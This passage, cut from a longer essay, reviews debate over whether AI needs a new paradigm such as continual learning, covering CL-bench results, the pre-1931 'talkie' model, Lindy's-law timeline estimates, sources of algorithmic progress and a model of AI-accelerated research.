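Weight changes could still get round the limit on depth. Suppose a model understands only the chapter on matrices, and distillation moves that understanding into its weights. Its lower layers may then recognise a matrix at once, which leaves more layers for the chapter on eigenvectors. Repeating the cycle might build a stack of concepts too deep for a single pass. Byrnes agrees that such a system would be a genuine continual learner, since its weights change, but he predicts that language models would not invent useful new concepts this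 way on their own. He gives little argument for that prediction and says that time will tell.

### Benchmarks of learning during use

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe that the field now treats continual learning largely as managing context. For instance, *From Context to Skills* (2026) has a model write a short file of skills for an unfamiliar context and puts the file at the top of later prompts, without changing the weights. This approach is limited by how well models can use the information in their context.

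Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, measured that ability. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that was invented, altered or very obscure, such as the laws of a fictional country or a new programming language, and set 1,899 tasks on them. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google solved these shares:

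| | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Finding laws in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |

More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. That fits Byrnes's view that longer chains of thought don't make up for missing understanding.

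The scoring makes the models look worse than they are. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer must meet all of them. If the requirements were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve about 25% of tasks. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers also broke a formatting instruction, which has little to do with learning. The knowledge is new mostly in its details. The laws of an invented country still rely on familiar ideas such as precedent, so a model can follow them without forming a new concept. The benchmark shows that models from 2025 used new information unreliably, which is a more ordinary problem than the one Byrnes describes.

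A single score also doesn't distinguish learning from starting ability. A model that scores 80% on both its first and last tasks has shown no measurable learning, even though it outscores one that improves from 40% to 60%. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that reports starting ability and improvement separately, then changes the environment to test whether the improvement lasts.

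### Models that have never met the subject

Byrnes said that nobody had run his linear algebra experiment. The nearest thing to it is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained only on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The training text was 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Talkie can't test Byrnes's own example, because matrices date from the 19th century, but its training text should contain nothing about programming a digital computer.

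Levine and colleagues showed models of this kind, at several sizes, a few short Python programs and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, an idea that was well known before 1931.

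Byrnes would predict roughly this result, but it only weakly supports his view. talkie is small by current standards, and much of its training text came from poor scans. In controlled tests, training on machine-scanned text gave models only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions of the same text. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a converted copy of the model, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, which is too short for a proper textbook. Even a success would have been open to doubt, because some later text got through the filter, and the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

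A decisive experiment would need a much stronger model, a subject missing from its training text, and questions that the textbooks do not answer. It would also need a second copy of the model, with its weights trained on the same textbooks, because a failure with fixed weights means little if the model cannot learn the subject by any method.

| Fixed weights, books in context | Weights updated on the same books | What it would mean |
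|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds or fails | Byrnes is wrong about this subject |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fixed weights are the obstacle, as he says |
| Fails | Fails | The model or the training method is too weak to tell |

If the model could answer without the books, the subject must have leaked into its training data. Linear algebra is hard to withhold because physics, statistics and machine learning all use it, and removing all of that text could weaken the model for reasons unrelated to linear algebra. A control model trained with the same amount of other technical text removed would show how large that effect is.

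The questions could test Byrnes's explanation as well as his prediction. If serial depth is the cause, a model with fixed weights should cope with questions that need one or two new concepts but fail on those that need many in a row. A network with more layers but the same number of parameters should get further before it fails. If the model does as badly on questions that need one new concept as on those that need many, the cause is something else, perhaps the careless reading that Dou and colleagues found.

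## How large an advance is missing, and of what kind

If fixed weights are the obstacle, someone will have to invent a method that removes it. People who expect this often conclude that human-level AI is a long way off. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that this doesn't follow. Even if AI needs another advance as large as the language model or deep learning, he thinks there is a 25% chance that advance will come within three to five years.

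### Estimating the wait

Alexander's landmarks are neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024). Sceptics disagree about how far back in this sequence a successor would have to diverge. On LeCun's view, the missing advance is about as large as the transformer, while Marcus's view suggests a larger one.

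To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. His numbers follow from one assumption, that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two such advances. Suppose *t* years have passed since the last one, and that this is a share *f* of the whole gap. The gap is then *t*/*f* years long. The next advance comes within *x* years if *t*/*f* is at most *t* + *x*, which means that *f* is at least *t*/(*t* + *x*). Since *f* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of this is

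1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*) = *x*/(*t* + *x*)

The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance of an equal advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The chance reaches 90% only after 81 years.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% |
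| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 5% | 8% | 14% |

The answer depends mostly on which row one picks, and the formula doesn't determine that choice. A different calculation from the same list gives a somewhat lower figure. Four of Alexander's landmarks are at least as large as the transformer, and they span about 70 years, or one every 17.5 years. If such advances arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 1 − e^(−3/17.5), or 16%. Alexander's list omits backpropagation, the 1980s method still used to calculate how to adjust the weights of nearly all neural networks. Adding it raises the figure to 19%.

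Both calculations estimate when an advance of a given size will arrive, but that advance may not be the one that is missing. The transformer was a huge advance, but it didn't give networks a way to keep learning during use. If only one in three transformer-sized advances would supply what is missing, the 25% falls to about 8%.

### Will the pace hold, and can compute switch over?

Researchers may make the easy discoveries first, so the next advance could take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. Economic history supports his first point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research. They also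 cite estimates that leading AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Growth that fast can't last, because a company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.5-fold a year would employ over a million people after six years.

Most of these researchers are also improving language models, not looking for a replacement. Alexander himself says that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, so he can't fully count their staff as part of the search. If scaling stalls, he expects them to try proposals they already have after a few months of confusion. One exception is Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, who has raised $3 billion for his own company, Safe Superintelligence. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that another age of research would begin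 in 2026.

Alexander's estimate also assumes that a new method could use existing compute almost at once. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. Companies scaled up reinforcement learning quickly, which supports this assumption, but they were adding it to a network they already knew how to train. Developers learned only in 2022, from Chinchilla, how best to divide compute between a transformer's size and the amount of text it is trained on.

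In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, argue that much research on model design has gone into making large amounts of compute usable at all. As runs grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out. A new kind of network would have its own versions of these problems. If it learned from experience in the world, its training would also be limited by how fast that experience came in, however many processors it had. Switching to it would probably take less than the five years the transformer took, but it would not be immediate.

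### A sceptic's predictions, graded

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case*, predicted that no known method would lead to artificial general intelligence. Ruthenis guessed that the few missing insights would take 5 to 15 years, which puts them between 2030 and 2040. Alexander's median for a transformer-sized advance is 2035, which falls within that range. The two disagree about what present methods can do in the meantime, and some results already bear on that question.

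| Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 improves on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4, and the pattern continues to GPT-6 | OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index | GPT-5 is not a fair test; wrong for GPT-6 |
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | They did so in 2026 | Too early |
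| RL won't generalise much beyond tasks that are easy to check | Practice on mathematics improved conversation, but agents failed at open-ended research | Unsettled |
| Reports of AI innovations will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Mathematicians and proof checkers confirmed major results; credit for a novel enzyme system is in dispute | Wrong in mathematics |
| Agents will remain poor at staying on target through long tasks | METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 1 hour to at least 16 | Wrong for tasks with a defined goal |
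| Rival views will lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Many experts moved towards short timelines in early 2026 | Wrong |

QbitAI reported that Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how the mood among experts changed. Even people who followed the trends closely underestimated them. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster at METR finds that predictions made on 14 January 2026 about software engineering that year looked much too conservative within about two months.

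Ruthenis also argued that if the models had the beginnings of general ability, the simple AutoGPT loop of 2023 would have brought it out, without elaborate scaffolds and costly training. Models have since come to need less help of this kind. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 even with a plain harness, and OpenAI says that nearly all its October manuscripts needed only one prompt. The models' need for help in 2025 therefore didn't show that they lacked what they would need to work with less help a year later.

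Ruthenis allowed that if models solved mathematics, the forecast's other predictions might fail too. Models have not solved mathematics, but their results in 2026 go well beyond what Ruthenis expected. Ruthenis also describes the models' skills as separate points in the space of problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. This part of the case has held up better, since it is consistent with the models' near-zero scores in obscure programming languages.

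In the same month, a week before he joined Anthropic, Carlini (2025) argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* for much wider margins of error. Physical laws explain why no tower or hot-air balloon can reach the moon, but nobody knows a comparable law for language models. People draw lines that they expect models never to cross. Chess models trained only on games by weak players have played better than any of those players, which crossed one line, that a model can't do better than its training data. Carlini thought that producing new knowledge might be the last line, but noted that most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. He still expected some fundamental limit, but admitted that he had no evidence for it and no idea what it would be.

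### Teaching skills one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that AI companies pay many suppliers to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that the companies are wasting this effort if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

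Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and each day's work includes a hundred small tasks like this one, so nobody will build a separate training programme for each.

Patel concedes that teaching a model to use browsers and other common tools once, during training, costs less than having every copy learn separately, but he says that most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company. He also considers the reply that companies need this crude training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on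 unsuccessfully for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because it shows only what companies expect in the near future. If an Excel environment pays for itself within a year, it is worth building even if a general learner arrives in three. His argument counts against a human-like learner arriving within months, but is little evidence against Alexander's three to five years. Patel himself expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, and thought reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

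One of Patel's readers points out that a group of models can learn quickly even if each of them learns slowly. If a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect that practice in parallel, and other agents could build the training environments. This works for learning to use office software, but not for learning to win a war, because the copies can't each practice in a different war.

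### Where the measured gains came from

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel doubts that models now learn much more from a given amount of data than they used to. He thinks companies have mostly broadened and improved the data instead. This seems to conflict with the fast algorithmic progress that researchers report. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year.

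Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind that number. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together implies a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer. When the researchers combined the changes, they measured a 7.9-fold improvement.

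Most of the missing gains came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. A trick that saves half the compute saves half at any size, but the transformer's lead over the LSTM widened as the researchers trained larger networks. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives these factors:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
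| Better balance of network size and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total leaves out better data, which may explain some of the remaining 6.5-fold difference from Ho's estimate. The extrapolation is very long, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The researchers also concede that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

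If most progress came from two changes, the yearly rate can mislead. In a series of ever larger modern models, the measured advantage over LSTMs of the same size grows by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Algorithmic progress measured against an old method may therefore come mostly from larger budgets.

Other work gives more of the credit to data, as Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han trained small models using every combination of seven published model designs and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains overlap more than Patel and Han suggest. Their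 combined figure is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold.

Small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, so data may have mattered less in the largest runs. Most of the collections were also different selections from the same copy of the web, and filtering it again can bring only limited gains.

These rates are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some assumptions can shift an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. All the estimates also measure how much compute developers need to reach an existing level of performance. A method that let a model keep learning for months might not reduce that amount at all when it first appeared.

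### What the proposed directions would change

Several researchers have proposed a different kind of advance. They disagree about the remedy largely because they disagree about the fault.

| Direction | How it works | What it is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | The weights keep changing during use | Models can't build lasting expertise |
| World models (LeCun) | A network learns to predict the consequences of actions, then plans by comparing predictions | Text teaches too little about the physical world |
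| Program synthesis (Chollet) | A search finds a short program that reproduces a few examples | Networks need too many examples and apply rules inexactly |
| Learning from experience (Sutton) | An agent learns from the results of its own actions | Imitation ties a model to what people already know |
| Reward-based pretraining (Improbable AI) | Reinforcement learning comes first, on artificial tasks | Reasoning is mixed up with memorised knowledge |
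| More of the present recipe | Larger runs, better data and more practice tasks | Models are unreliable, and training leaves gaps |

A world model in LeCun's sense predicts a simplified description of what will happen, leaving out details that nobody could predict. It would predict that a dropped glass will break, but not where each piece will land. In September 2026 LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French publication Alliancy. The best argument for his view comes from robotics. Patel notes that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough. Yet companies have to visit a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes. But this shows only that present methods learn physical skills slowly, and a better learning method of any kind might fix that.

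Program synthesis has the clearest results, but they are mixed. AlexNot was extremely cheap to run, but it solved far fewer ARC-AGI-2 tasks than the best language models now do. Program synthesis and language models are also merging, because a language model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it is also searching for a program.

Sutton models his proposal on AlphaZero. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games and could play millions of matches quickly. Most work outside games has no simulator that exact and fast.

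Improbable AI also cites AlphaZero as a precedent, and proposes to start training with rewards instead of text. A randomly initialised network would almost never solve a real problem, so rewards would have almost nothing to reinforce. The proposal therefore begins with simplified artificial tasks. It also limits how much text the network can look at when reasoning and keeps knowledge in a separate memory, so that the network can't rely on accidental patterns. In a small test of judging whether vectors are at right angles, networks trained by rewards alone generalised better than networks that had first learned from examples, but nobody has shown that this works for language in general.

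Continual learning has a commercial obstacle as well as a technical one. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that companies replace their best models every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again after each upgrade. Patel describes a possible solution from Millidge, in which many agents learn different jobs and a central model periodically absorbs what they have learned. He expects diminishing returns, since the millionth agent working as a consultant will rarely see anything important that the others missed.

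The current approach, scaling plus reinforcement learning, is the only one that has produced results across many fields, but it has also received nearly all the money. The lack of such results from other approaches is therefore weak evidence against them.

### Could AI find the missing method?

If AI systems sped up research enough, a delay of ten years might shrink to two or three. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or compute, if

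*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

The return on research, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The researchers assume that both grow about threefold a year, so *r* is 1. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is *c*. A tenfold efficiency gain adds about 15 points to Epoch's index, so *c* is about 6.5 in the model's natural-log units. The increase in research productivity per index point is *u*, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

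The best available figure for *u* is lower. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. The researchers compared this with a 16-point rise on the index since February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

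This conclusion could easily change, however. The 9% is an average, and recent points may have been worth more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The result also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year for pretraining, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Ho of tenfold a year for all methods together. If we use tenfold and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be accelerating. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which of these figures is right.

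Even a loop that starts to accelerate may soon stop accelerating. Suppose that two parts of training each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares present agents to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think the agents find only the low-hanging fruit.

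Better training data could be one of the easier improvements. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could train small models on different texts and compare the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further, arguing that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it. Such work would mainly speed up progress with current training methods.

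A new learning method is harder to find this way. Unlike the loose questions that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to answer, it can be tested objectively, by checking whether a model that uses it keeps improving. But the test may take a great deal of compute or time. The transformer's advantage was modest in small networks, so an agent that ran only small experiments could have passed it over. A method for learning over months might need months of use before anyone could tell that it worked. Automated researchers could propose many more candidates than people do, but they would still have to find the compute for those tests and wait for the results.
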